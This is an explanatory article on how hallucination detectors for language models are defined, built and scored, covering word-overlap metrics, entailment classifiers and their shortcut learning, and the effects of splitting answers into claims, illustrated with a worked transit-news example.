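# Detecting fluent but unsupported answers from language models: classifiers, decision rules and their limits

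## What counts as an unsupported answer, and how detectors are scored

A large language model is a program trained on a large amount of text to predict the next word of a passage. People use these models to summarize documents and answer questions, and some of the answers contain statements that are false or that the supplied documents do not support. Researchers call such statements hallucinations. A hallucination detector is a second program that takes an answer, usually with some evidence, and estimates whether the answer contains hallucinations. Developers use detectors to stop bad answers before they reach users, and researchers use them to compare models.

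A language model can give a wrong date in a grammatically perfect sentence, so fluency is not evidence that an answer is supported. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns from examples of fluent language with no labels marking statements as true or false (OpenAI, *Why language models hallucinate*, 2025). *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) shows that errors at this stage are unavoidable on facts that lack repeated support in the training text, such as one person's birthday, but not on recurring patterns such as grammar.

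"Hallucination" has no settled meaning. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, gave the standard definition as generated content that is "nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content". Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, argue for a narrower definition that counts only confident errors. They found that only 35% of text-based papers with "hallucination" in the title at five major conferences between 2021 and 2025 defined it as a confident or plausible error. A broad definition is more useful for analyzing detectors, because they differ in which part of it they test. Here, a hallucination is content in a model's answer that its evidence does not support or that is false. Even under this definition, a bare "I don't know" is not a hallucination, because it makes no claim to check.

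### Faithfulness and factual correctness

The definition joins two tests. *Faithfulness* is whether the supplied source supports the answer. *Factual correctness* is whether the answer is true of the world, whatever the source contains. A short news item shows how they come apart:

> The city council has approved $4.2 million for light rail. Mayor Ortiz says the plan will cut commuting times. Council member Hsu voted against it.

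If a user asks a model to summarize the item, the same sentence in the summary can receive different verdicts depending on facts outside the item.

| Claim in the summary | The facts | Faithful? | Factually correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The council approved $4.2 million. | The figure in the item is right. | Yes | Yes |
| The council approved $4.2 million. | The item has a misprint; the council approved $2.4 million. | Yes | No |
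| Construction will begin next spring. | The item gives no date, but the city's schedule has work starting next spring. | No | Yes |
| Construction will begin next spring. | The item gives no date, and work will start three years from now. | No | No |

A detector that compares the summary with the news item alone will pass the misprinted figure and flag the true start date. The two tests can also give opposite results for a single claim. In an example from *The Map of Misbelief* (2025), the supplied text says Google was founded in 2001 and the model answers 1998, which is correct but unfaithful to that text.

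Which verdict matters depends on the task. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a passage that places Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street and a user who asks where Holmes lives. The model replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. A summarization researcher might call that a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while a researcher who works on questions without a source might not, because it is true. Liu, Gangal and colleagues want every evaluation to specify its reference world (what counts as true) and its conflict policy (which source prevails when two disagree). The policy is easy to choose for a summary because the source text prevails, so a faithful summary of the transit item reproduces the misprint. The choice is harder for a chatbot that answers from retrieved documents, since a user who asks what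 the council spent probably wants the real figure.

### Contradicted and unsupported claims

A claim can fail the faithfulness test in two ways. If the evidence conflicts with it, the claim is *contradicted*. If the evidence neither backs it nor conflicts with it, the claim is *unsupported*. Here is an answer to the request for a summary that contains both:

> The council has approved $4.2 million for light rail, with council member Hsu voting in favor. Construction will begin next spring.

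The item supports the claim about the money and contradicts the claim about Hsu's vote. It contains nothing about construction, so the start date is unsupported, and the item can't settle whether it is true. The answer also leaves out Mayor Ortiz. That may make it a poorer summary, but the omission adds no claim that could be unsupported or contradicted. If the answer had included the mayor, its wording would have mattered. The item supports "Ortiz says the plan will cut commuting times" but not "The plan will cut commuting times", because it gives only a politician's forecast on that point.

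Researchers usually call contradicted content an *intrinsic* hallucination and unsupported content an *extrinsic* one. Ji and colleagues illustrate both with an article on an Ebola vaccine that US regulators approved in 2019. A summary that gives the year as 2021 contains an intrinsic hallucination, while one that adds that China has begun trials of a COVID-19 vaccine contains an extrinsic one, because the article does not mention those trials.

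The meanings of "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" have shifted between papers, so it helps to check each paper's definition. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, classified errors by where the material came from. They counted "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan" as intrinsic because the model had misused terms from the article, although the article left open whether Khan had held the post. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023) reserves "extrinsic" for output that neither the source nor external knowledge bases can verify. Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, use it for content inconsistent with the model's training data. The terms "contradicted" and "unsupported" avoid this confusion.

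An unsupported claim can still be true, and how often it is seems to depend on who or what added it. Maynez and colleagues had trained annotators mark one-sentence summaries that several systems had generated for 500 BBC articles. More than 70% of the summaries contained hallucinations, mostly extrinsic (adding information not in the article), and over 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations were wrong. The annotators also found extrinsic content in 73.1% of the summary sentences written by BBC journalists, but Maynez and colleagues presumed those sentences to be true. The systems in that study are long obsolete, so the 90% figure should not carry over to current models. However, a detector given only the article would still treat the systems' additions and the journalists' additions alike.

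Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, write the two tests as formulas. Let R be a reference text and c a claim in the answer. R ⊨ c means that R gives sufficient evidence for c, and R ⊨ ¬c means that R contradicts c. An answer then counts as hallucinated

- under the faithfulness criterion, if R ⊭ c for at least one claim c;
- under the factual-correctness criterion, if for at least one claim c either R ⊨ ¬c, or c is a specific factual claim (a date, a name, a number) and is false.

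If the transit answer left out the words about Hsu and construction really did begin next spring, the faithfulness formula would still label the answer hallucinated, but the factual formula would label it sound. A published score therefore depends on the criterion used to label the test data. The factual formula treats the reference as correct, so the answer "1998" fails it too if the reference gives 2001.

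Under both formulas, one bad claim makes an answer unsupported, however many good claims it contains. The definition is therefore asymmetric even before a detector adds its own rule.

### The parts of a detector

Most detectors that check an answer against a source have the same parts in the same order: evidence, claim scores, aggregation, threshold and action. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar, 2026) describes a compact example, HallDetect.

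HallDetect uses the source document as evidence and cuts it into passages of several lengths. A small language model splits the answer into atomic claims, which are short statements that can be checked separately. The transit answer yields three: the council approved $4.2 million for light rail, Hsu voted in favor, and construction will begin next spring. An entailment classifier then compares every claim with every passage and gives the probabilities that the passage entails, contradicts or is neutral towards the claim. HallDetect's score for a claim is the highest entailment probability from any passage minus the highest contradiction probability from any passage.

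The claim about the money might score 0.97 − 0.01 = 0.96, the claim about Hsu's vote 0.03 − 0.95 = −0.92, and the claim about the start date 0.04 − 0.03 = 0.01 (these numbers are invented). A strongly negative score indicates a contradicted claim, and a score near zero indicates an unsupported one.

An aggregation rule turns the claim scores into one score for the answer. Under HallDetect's rule, the whole answer receives the maximum hallucination score of 1 if any claim scores zero or less, as the claim about Hsu does. The threshold is the score at which the detector starts to flag answers, which was 0.5 in the published tests of HallDetect. The action is what the surrounding system does with a flagged answer. It might withhold the answer, have the model write another, pass it to a person or display it with a warning. The harm from a mistake depends on the action, since a needless warning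 is a small nuisance but a needless refusal can leave a user without an answer they needed.

Other detectors implement these parts differently or omit some. A language model that judges a whole answer at once produces no separate claim scores, and some methods work without evidence. When the evidence is world knowledge, *Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026) attaches a date to it, since a correct answer about the latest Summer Olympics goes out of date every four years. The paper also treats aggregation and thresholding as part of what a test measures. Two teams can publish different results from the same claim scores if they combine them differently.

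### Counting the errors

To score a detector, researchers run it on answers whose status they already know. Suppose a test set holds 200 answers, 40 of them hallucinated and 160 sound, and a detector produces these (invented) counts:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Sound | 16 | 144 | 160 |
| Total | 46 | 154 | 200 |

The 10 hallucinated answers that the detector did not flag are *misses*, or false negatives. The 16 sound answers that it flagged are *false alarms*, or false positives. The common measures are ratios of counts like these.

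- Precision is the share of flagged answers that are hallucinated: 30/46 = 65.2%.
- Recall is the share of hallucinated answers that the detector flags: 30/40 = 75%.
- The miss rate is the rest of the hallucinated answers: 10/40 = 25%.
- The false-alarm rate is the share of sound answers that the detector flags: 16/160 = 10%.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall: 2 × 0.652 × 0.75 / (0.652 + 0.75) = 69.8%.
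- Balanced accuracy is the mean of the recall on hallucinated answers and the recall on sound ones: (75% + 90%)/2 = 82.5%.

Plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is 174/200, or 87%. That is only 7 percentage points above a detector that never flags anything, which would have 80% plain accuracy on the same answers but a balanced accuracy of 50%.

The false-alarm rate and precision are easy to confuse. The false-alarm rate is the share of sound answers that the detector flags, which here is one in ten. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, which here is about two thirds, because 16 of the 46 flags are wrong. Precision also depends on the base rate, the share of all answers that are hallucinated.

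F1 scores also need a label, because papers calculate them differently. Oukelmoun and colleagues report F1 for the hallucinated class, as in the list above. This version leaves out the 144 sound answers that passed. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) reports macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for hallucinated and sound answers. In the example, the sound class has an F1 of 91.7%, which raises the average to 80.7%. An F1 of 70% in one paper and 81% in another may therefore describe the same performance.

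Balanced accuracy gives both classes equal weight, but it can hide which kind of error a detector makes. Liu, Xue and colleagues tested several models on 2,675 answers written from supplied sources, of which 943 were hallucinated. Two of the models, *pplx* and *gpt-6-sol*, each had a balanced accuracy of about 82.7%. *pplx* is a decision model, which returns only a choice among fixed labels with a probability for each, while *gpt-6-sol* is a general-purpose language model. *pplx* missed 31.5% of the hallucinated answers (about 297) and raised false alarms on 3.2% of the sound ones (about 55). *gpt-6-sol* missed 5.9% (about 56) and raised false alarms on 28.8% (about 499). Most users would prefer one of these error patterns to the other. Valjakka and colleagues report the miss and false-alarm rates separately for this reason, and anyone choosing a detector needs both.

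### AUROC

All these figures depend on the threshold. If the detector in the table flagged answers at a lower score, it might catch 36 of the 40 hallucinated answers but raise 48 false alarms. The miss rate would fall to 10% and the false-alarm rate would rise to 30%. F1 would drop from 69.8% to 58.1%, while balanced accuracy would fall only slightly, from 82.5% to 80%.

Researchers can evaluate a detector's scores without choosing a single threshold by plotting recall against the false-alarm rate at every possible threshold. This plot is the receiver operating characteristic curve, and AUROC is the area under it. AUROC equals the chance that the detector scores a random hallucinated answer above a random sound one, with a tie counting as half. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ordering.

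A detector might score three hallucinated answers at 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and four sound answers at 0.7, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. These answers form twelve pairs of one hallucinated and one sound answer. The hallucinated answer scores higher in ten of them, and the two exceptions both involve the sound answer at 0.7. The AUROC is therefore 10/12, or 0.83.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Halving all seven scores leaves it at 0.83, but a detector with a fixed threshold of 0.5 would then flag nothing. A high AUROC therefore suggests that a useful threshold may exist, but the user still has to find it.

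## Why word overlap misses fluent errors

The easiest score for a detector to compute is a count of the words an answer shares with a trusted text. The usual measure of this lexical overlap is ROUGE, a family of scores that Chin-Yew Lin published in 2004 for grading machine-written summaries. Overlap is a reasonable rough sign of faithfulness, since a summary that copies whole sentences from its source is usually faithful. It fails when a wrong answer contains the source's words or a sound answer is worded differently.

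### How ROUGE-L works

Hallucination researchers mostly use ROUGE-L, which compares an answer with a second text in four steps.

1. Split both texts into words, ignoring capitals and punctuation.
2. Find the longest common subsequence (LCS), which is the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order. Other words may stand in between.
3. Divide the length of the LCS by the number of words in the answer to get precision, and by the number of words in the other text to get recall.
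4. Take the harmonic mean of the two, the F-score. This equals twice the length of the LCS divided by the total number of words in both texts.

Precision and recall are shares of words here. For a detector they are shares of answers, as in the previous section.

The transit item has 25 words, counting "$4.2" as one:

> The city council has approved $4.2 million for light rail. Mayor Ortiz says the plan will cut commuting times. Council member Hsu voted against it.

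Suppose a summary contains the sentence "Mayor Ortiz voted against the plan." All six words occur in the item, but the item reports no vote by the mayor, so the claim is unsupported. The longest common subsequence (LCS) is "Mayor Ortiz voted against", which is four words long. "The plan" comes before "voted" in the item, so it does not extend the LCS. Precision is 4/6, recall is 4/25 and the F-score is 8/31.

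| Sentence in the summary | Status | LCS | Precision | Recall | F-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mayor Ortiz voted against the plan. | Unsupported | 4 | 0.67 | 0.16 | 0.26 |
| Mayor Ortiz voted against it. | Unsupported | 5 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| Local lawmakers agreed to fund light rail. | Sound | 2 | 0.29 | 0.08 | 0.13 |

Changing "the plan" to "it" gives the invented vote perfect precision, because all five words now appear in the item in the right order. The sound paraphrase has the lowest score in every column, so a detector that flags low overlap cannot flag the invented vote without also flagging the paraphrase, whatever its threshold.

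### Overlap with a reference answer

In question answering, word overlap is often measured against a *reference answer*, a short correct answer written in advance, instead of a source. This gives a rough test of factual correctness, whereas overlap with a source gives a rough test of faithfulness to that source. Developers can calculate overlap with a source for any answer that has one, but overlap with a reference answer works only for questions whose answers are already known. Researchers therefore use it mainly to label test answers, then score other detectors against those labels.

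A common rule labels an answer hallucinated if its ROUGE-L F-score against the reference is below 0.3. *The Illusion of Progress* (Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of how ROUGE goes wrong on short questions. The four steps above give the F-scores below.

| Question | Reference | Model's answer | F-score | Label at 0.3 | In fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| When was *Pride and Prejudice* written? | 1813 | Pride and Prejudice was written by Jane Austen and published in 1813. | 0.15 | Hallucinated | Sound |
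| What is one thing a topographic map shows? | Relief | Elevation | 0 | Hallucinated | Sound |
| How many episodes are in season 14 of *Grey's Anatomy*? | 24 episodes | 23 episodes | 0.50 | Sound | Wrong |

The first kind of error was the most frequent because extra words lower the F-score. If the reference is one word and an answer of n words contains it, the F-score is 2/(n + 1). This is below 0.3 for any answer of six or more words, so a correct answer in a full sentence will usually count as a hallucination.

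### Checking the labels against people

Janiak and colleagues measured how serious this problem is. They had two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, answer 3,610 questions from NQ-Open (real Google searches), 3,842 from TriviaQA and 4,150 from SQuAD. They then labelled every answer twice, once using ROUGE-L with a threshold of 0.3 and once using GPT-4o-mini to compare the answer with the reference. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was factually incorrect or if the model refused to answer. Counting refusals can affect the results, since Llama refused 924 of the SQuAD questions in one setting.

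Three people also checked 200 of Mistral's answers to NQ-Open questions. The paper gives rates for this sample but not counts, though a split of 70 hallucinated and 130 non-hallucinated answers reproduces all the published figures.

| Labeller | Precision | Recall | Misses (of 70) | False alarms (of 130) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L at 0.3 | 0.401 | 0.957 | 3 | 100 |
| GPT-4o-mini as judge | 0.736 | 0.957 | 3 | 24 |

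ROUGE caught nearly every error because it flagged 167 of the 200 answers. At this threshold its weakness is false alarms. A lower threshold would reduce them, but it would also let through more answers like "23 episodes", which passes even at 0.3. (One passage of the paper credits ROUGE with high precision and blames it for missing many errors, which is the reverse of its own table.)

The precision of 0.401 is probably not typical, because Janiak and colleagues deliberately chose answers on which ROUGE and the judge disagreed, to study ROUGE's failures. The sample can't consist only of disagreements, since both labellers caught 67 of the 70 errors, but it contains more of them than a random sample would. Across all three question sets, with the judge's labels taken as correct, ROUGE's precision averaged 0.629 for Mistral and 0.728 for Llama. ROUGE still flags far more answers than the judge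 in some settings. When Mistral answered NQ-Open questions without first seeing any sample answers, ROUGE labelled 7.8% of its answers correct and the judge 39.0%.

### Scores that depended on ROUGE

Bad labels distort the scores of every detector tested on them. Janiak and colleagues scored several existing detectors against both sets of labels. The table gives the AUROC of four of these detectors, and of answer length, for Mistral on NQ-Open with no sample answers in the prompt.

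| Score used to detect hallucinations | ROUGE labels | Judge labels |
|---|---|---|
| Number of words or tokens in the answer | 0.934 | 0.634 |
| eRank (how varied the model's internal representations are) | 0.925 | 0.678 |
| Eigenscore (how consistent those representations are across repeated answers) | 0.873 | 0.669 |
| Perplexity (how improbable the model found its own words) | 0.852 | 0.584 |
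| Semantic entropy (how much the meaning varies across repeated answers) | 0.836 | 0.729 |

The paper's headline figure is a 45.9% drop for perplexity, which is the fall of 0.268 divided by the lower score. As a share of the original score, the fall is 31%.

The top row suggests why the scores were so high. Length predicts ROUGE labels better than all four detectors do because ROUGE penalizes long answers, so a detector that tracks length can predict the label without detecting an error. Eigenscore's correlation with length is 0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral. Repeating an answer's sentences four times also raised the AUROC under ROUGE labels from 0.852 to 0.964 on NQ-Open, even though repetition adds no information.

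For Llama, however, perplexity and semantic entropy did slightly better under the judge's labels than under ROUGE's, averaged over the three question sets. Adding five sample questions with short answers to the prompt also shrank most of the gaps, presumably because the models then answered as briefly as the references. Even with these examples, Mistral's average AUROC for perplexity was 0.777 under ROUGE's labels and 0.635 under the judge's. A published AUROC based on ROUGE labels could therefore be roughly right or badly inflated, depending on how wordy the model's answers were.

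The judge's labels also contain errors, since about a quarter of its flags in the human-checked sample were wrong. But it made far fewer errors than word overlap did, and its errors are less likely to follow length so closely.

### Answer length as a detector

Answer length takes almost no computation to measure, and it still has some predictive power under the judge's labels. With sample answers in the prompt, the average length of ten answers to the same question had an AUROC of 0.713 for Mistral, behind only semantic entropy at 0.732. For Llama it reached 0.721, but most of the complex methods, four in all, did better, with perplexity highest at 0.784. The length of a single answer scored 0.693 for Mistral and 0.671 for Llama.

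This works because wrong answers in these tests tended to be long, but it also depends on the prompt. In another experiment, Janiak and colleagues asked for answers "as briefly as possible", and incorrect answers averaged 2.2 times the length of correct ones. The ratio was 1.35 with no instruction about length and 1.00 when they asked for detailed answers, which gives a length detector almost no signal. Accuracy also fell from 69.7% in the briefest setting to 60.4% in the most detailed. This may be because a long answer makes more claims that could be wrong, but the experiment does not isolate the reason, and the paper is inconsistent about whether length is a cause of errors or a by-product.

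Length is more useful as a baseline than as a product feature. If a new detector can't beat a word count on the same answers, its developers have little evidence that it detects anything beyond wordiness.

### Similarity between embeddings

An obvious fix is to compare meanings instead of words. BERTScore does this with *embeddings*, lists of numbers that represent each word in its context. Words used in similar ways get similar numbers, so "elevation" can match "relief" despite the different spelling.

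Embeddings can also hide errors, because they place words with similar uses close together. "23" and "24" have similar uses, as do two politicians' names, and even "for" and "against" appear in much the same contexts, so two sentences can be close in embedding space and still disagree on the one detail the user asked about. A detector therefore needs to model support separately from similarity in meaning. In the tests by Janiak and colleagues, BERTScore predicted the judge's labels less well than ROUGE, with an AUROC of 0.769 against 0.878 for Llama and 0.730 against 0.825 for Mistral.

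### Classifiers that learn to match words

Entailment classifiers are supposed to judge whether one text follows from another. They are trained on pairs of sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, labeled for whether the first entails the second. But a classifier learns whatever predicts the labels, and word overlap predicts them well. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) searched MNLI, a standard training set of about 393,000 pairs, for hypotheses made up entirely of words from the premise. The premise entailed the hypothesis in 2,158 of these pairs and did not in 261. A classifier that answered "entailed" whenever the premise contained every word of the hypothesis would be right on about 89% of these pairs.

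McCoy and colleagues built a test set called HANS to find out whether classifiers had learned this shortcut. In half of its pairs, matching words gives the wrong answer. The best of the four classifiers they tested was BERT, then a leading language model from Google. BERT had 84% accuracy on ordinary MNLI pairs, but on the misleading pairs it scored far below the 50% that guessing would give.

In *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024) later tested eight general-purpose language models on pairs from HANS. The table shows accuracy on the misleading pairs for BERT and for two of the eight models answering without step-by-step reasoning.

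| What matches | Example of a false inference | BERT | Llama 2 13B | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All the words, in any order | The doctor was paid by the actor → The doctor paid the actor | 16% | 42.2% | 100% |
| An unbroken run of words | The doctor near the actor danced → The actor danced | 4% | 6.0% | 73.5% |
| A complete clause | If the artist slept, the actor ran → The artist slept | 16% | 0.8% | 80.0% |

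The mayor's forecast in the transit item is the same kind of trap, because "The plan will cut commuting times" appears there as a complete clause. BERT was right on 22% of the HANS pairs whose second sentence is a clause taken from after a verb such as "said". It was right on none of the pairs that only swap subject and object, such as "The senators mentioned the artist" and "The artist mentioned the senators".

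GPT-4 did much better than BERT, though it still accepted about a quarter of the false inferences based on an unbroken run of words. Step-by-step reasoning raised Llama 2 13B's accuracy on misleading clauses from 0.8% to 41.7%, but lowered its accuracy on entailed clauses from 95.9% to 53.9%. The model no longer accepted nearly everything, but it had not become much better at telling the two kinds of clause apart. A detector that changed in this way would miss fewer unsupported answers but wrongly flag more supported ones.

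All of these models are now old, so the HANS results are weak evidence about the strongest current ones. A different test suggests that newer models also rely on more than sentence meaning. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) tested models on MNLI with the nouns missing and found that DeepSeek-V4-Pro kept 49% of its above-chance accuracy and GPT-4o kept 56%. Without nouns it is often impossible to tell who did what, so some of the correct labels probably came from other cues or from memory of the test set.

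Small classifiers remain common in detectors because they need little compute, but word overlap still misleads them. *UNMASK* (2026) retested BERT after ordinary training on MNLI and found 9.5% accuracy on the HANS pairs where overlap points to the wrong answer. The paper's method for removing shortcuts raised this to an average of 54%, with large differences between runs.

Better training data can help more. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 pairs built like those in HANS to BERT's training data, its accuracy on HANS rose to 100%. The gain carried over only partly to another group's set of comparisons, such as "the cat is not more nasty than the dog". Accuracy on the misleading pairs in that set rose from 28% to 73% for short sentences but only from 26% to 33% for long ones.

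Zhang, Baldridge and He (2019), in *PAWS*, found much the same in paraphrase detection. Their test set contains pairs such as "flights from New York to Florida" and "flights from Florida to New York". BERT had over 90% accuracy on ordinary question pairs but 33% on these. Adding about 12,000 such pairs to its training data raised its accuracy on them to 85%. A simpler model that ignored word order did not learn from the extra pairs, because it could not distinguish phrases with exactly the same words, such as the two flight descriptions.

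The shortcut also affects classifiers designed to detect hallucinations. In *Spurious Correlations in Reference-Free Evaluation of Text Generation*, Durmus, Ladhak and Hashimoto (2022) examined FactCC and DAE, two classifiers that check summaries against news articles. They compared the classifiers' scores with human ratings of faithfulness and with *density*, the average length of the passages that a summary copies from its article.

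| Classifier | Correlation with human ratings | Correlation with density |
|---|---|---|
| FactCC | 0.36 | 0.59 |
| DAE | 0.38 | 0.76 |

Copied text is more likely to be faithful, so a correlation with density doesn't prove a shortcut. Summarizers that paraphrase provide stronger evidence. Over all pairs drawn from 16 summarization systems, DAE picked the more faithful system 80% of the time, and density alone did so 81% of the time. Among systems that were both faithful and low in copying, DAE's accuracy fell to 38% and density's to 40%. Durmus and colleagues then trained a classifier with a penalty for encoding density, and it reached 59% on those systems, a clear gain but still only modestly better than the 50% expected from guessing.

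Newer detectors have reduced this weakness without removing it. Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, trained a small classifier only on surface features and used it to sort summaries by difficulty. They called a summary "easy" if the classifier was confident and right, and "hard" if it was confident and wrong. All six detectors they tested, including the entailment-based MiniCheck and a GPT-4o-mini judge, did best on the easy summaries and worse on the hard ones. The newer detectors held up better than the older ones on summaries of medium difficulty.

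Stock phrases such as "the document discusses" contain no facts, but appending them to summaries raised the average scores of four detectors by 0.1 to 0.15, about as much as correcting a real error did. In one hand-picked example, MiniCheck's score for a false claim about water rose from 0.005 to 0.49. The judge's scores hardly changed.

### What surface checks do well

Word overlap is still useful in some cases. In Ramprasad and Wallace's experiment, surface features were enough to predict the human verdict on the easy summaries, and even recent test sets contained errors of this simple kind. Density's 81% accuracy in ranking summarizers also shows that overlap is informative when systems differ widely in how much they copy.

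Surface checks are most dependable for names, dates and numbers. A program can extract each one from the answer and search for it in the source. If a summary of the transit item gives the cost as $4.8 million, the program finds no such figure in the source and flags the sentence. This takes a few lines of code, and a person can easily verify the flag. The check also catches an error that other methods can miss, because a sentence with one wrong digit has almost the same words and embedding as the correct one.

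Such a check will raise some false alarms. "$4,200,000" and "over $4 million" can correctly describe the same amount, so the program has to convert numbers to a common form and allow for rounding. It will also flag totals that the model calculated correctly from figures in the source.

The more serious limit is that the check can pass unsupported claims that reuse names or numbers from the item. "Hsu says the plan will cut commuting times" would pass because Hsu's name appears in the item, even though the item attributes that opinion to Ortiz. A matching name or number is therefore weak evidence of support, although a missing one is good evidence that a claim is unsupported. Developers can use the check to flag answers early, but answers that pass still need a detector that checks how the words relate to each other.

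## Checking claims against a source with trained classifiers

Many detectors use an entailment classifier to check whether a source supports a claim. Before the classifier runs, the detector splits the answer into claims, rewrites each claim so that it makes sense alone, and chooses the parts of the source to compare it with. A mistake in any of these steps can cause a false alarm or a miss even if the classifier makes no errors.

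### What an entailment classifier returns

In a detector, the premise is a passage from the source and the hypothesis is the claim. The classifier computes a score z for each of its three labels and converts the scores into probabilities:

P(entailment) = exp(z_E) / (exp(z_E) + exp(z_C) + exp(z_N))

The other two probabilities have the same denominator, so the three always sum to one. Suppose the premise is the whole transit item, in which the council approves $4.2 million for light rail, Mayor Ortiz predicts shorter commutes and council member Hsu votes against the plan. The classifier might give the three claims from the HallDetect example these probabilities, again invented:

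| Claim | Entailment | Contradiction | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| The council approved $4.2 million for light rail. | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Hsu voted in favor of the plan. | 0.03 | 0.95 | 0.02 |
| Construction will begin next spring. | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.93 |

The entailment column alone can't separate the contradicted claim from the unsupported one. Many detectors ignore the difference. *MiniCheck* (Tang, Laban and Durrett, 2024) merged "contradiction" and "neutral" into a single "unsupported" label because contradictions were rare in its test data. In *SummaC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021), adding the contradiction probability to the entailment probability made little difference. The best detector's balanced accuracy fell from 74.4% to 74.0%, while two weaker versions gained 0.4 and 1.0 points. The distinction is more useful once a claim has been flagged, since a program can correct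 a contradicted claim from the source but has to look elsewhere for evidence on an unsupported one.

### Splitting the answer

A sentence is often too large a unit to check. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) had people divide model-written biographies into atomic claims. ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 claims on average, and 40% of the sentences combined claims that Wikipedia supported with claims that it did not.

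A language model usually does the splitting, following a written prompt. It also has to make each claim understandable on its own. *CREDENCE* (2026) gives the example of a sentence saying that Albert Einstein published special relativity in 1905 and received the Nobel Prize in 1921. Splitting it at "and" produces a second claim that begins with "He", which a repair step replaces with Einstein's name. Similarly, the splitter has to combine a one-word answer such as "Two" with the question to make it a claim.

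The transit item shows what happens when a split goes wrong.

| In the summary | What the splitter produces | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hsu did not vote for the plan. (Sound) | Hsu voted for the plan. | A false contradiction |
| Mayor Ortiz says the plan will cut commuting times. (Sound) | The plan will cut commuting times. | A false alarm, because the item gives only the mayor's opinion |
| Council member Hsu voted in favor of the plan. (Contradicted) | Hsu is a council member. Hsu voted on the plan. | The error disappears |
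| Mayor Ortiz expects shorter commutes. She voted against the plan. (Second sentence unsupported) | She voted against the plan. | The error passes, because the item's sentence about Hsu seems to support it |

Developers try to prevent the first of these mistakes in the prompt. For example, the prompt in *TriQua* (2026) tells the model to keep words such as "not" inside the claim's main relation instead of moving them to a separate qualifier. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) treats the tension between making claims small and keeping their context as a main source of failure. Its remedy is to find evidence for each part of a claim and then score that evidence against the full claim. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, found no criterion in the literature that guarantees that splitting a claim will preserve its truth.

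Splitting too little is also risky. In an error analysis, *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) found a recurring pattern in which a statement with several parts was left unsplit and accepted when the evidence supported only some of them. For example, "The council approved $4.2 million, with Hsu voting in favor" could be accepted because the source confirms the $4.2 million, even if it doesn't confirm Hsu's vote.

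The way an answer is split also changes any score that counts claims. A FActScore is the share of an answer's claims that the knowledge source supports:

f(y) = (number of claims in y that the source supports) / (number of claims in y)

The three claims in the table of probabilities would score 1/3. If the splitter separated "The council approved money for light rail" from "The amount was $4.2 million", the same text would score 2/4. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) lists published prompts with different priorities, such as covering everything in the answer or keeping only verifiable claims. Belikova and Rykov therefore warn against comparing claim-level scores from systems that split answers differently.

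It isn't clear that splitting sentences into atomic claims improves the verdicts. Tang and colleagues tested several checkers on whole sentences and then on the claims in each sentence, typically two to four. They counted a sentence as supported only if all its claims were. Average balanced accuracy rose from 75.3% to 75.6% for GPT-4 and from 70.4% to 71.5% for AlignScore, an earlier small checker, but fell from 74.7% to 73.3% for the best version of MiniCheck. Checking the claims separately also took two to four times as much computation. Having GPT-4 resolve pronouns changed between 11% and 57% of the claims, depending on the dataset, but didn't improve any checker's average.

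Splitting a claim into smaller ones may matter more for finding evidence than for judging it. In *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026), splitting raised F1 by about 6 percentage points on a dataset where each smaller claim came with its own evidence. The gain disappeared when the smaller claims were all checked against the evidence for the full claim, and on another dataset splitting lowered macro-F1 by nearly 7 points. Tang and colleagues also expect pronoun resolution to matter for retrieval, because a search for "She voted against the plan" doesn't mention the mayor. A developer with a single short source can reasonably start by checking whole sentences. A developer who has to search for evidence, or tell the user exactly which detail is wrong, has a stronger reason to split.

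### Choosing the evidence

A summary can be checked against its source document, but when a model writes a biography without a source document, the detector has to find evidence first. FActScore's automated version searches Wikipedia for passages related to each claim, then prompts a language model with the passages and the claim to judge whether the claim is true or false. The biographies in the study contained 26 to 41 claims on average, depending on the model that wrote them, so even a short text needs dozens of checks.

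The retrieved passages make a large difference to how many claims a model accepts. Human annotators found support for 42.5% of the claims made by InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model. ChatGPT accepted 82.1% of those claims when it checked them from memory, and 47.6% when it was given passages from Wikipedia. A model that can write plausible falsehoods may also accept them when it has no source to check them against.

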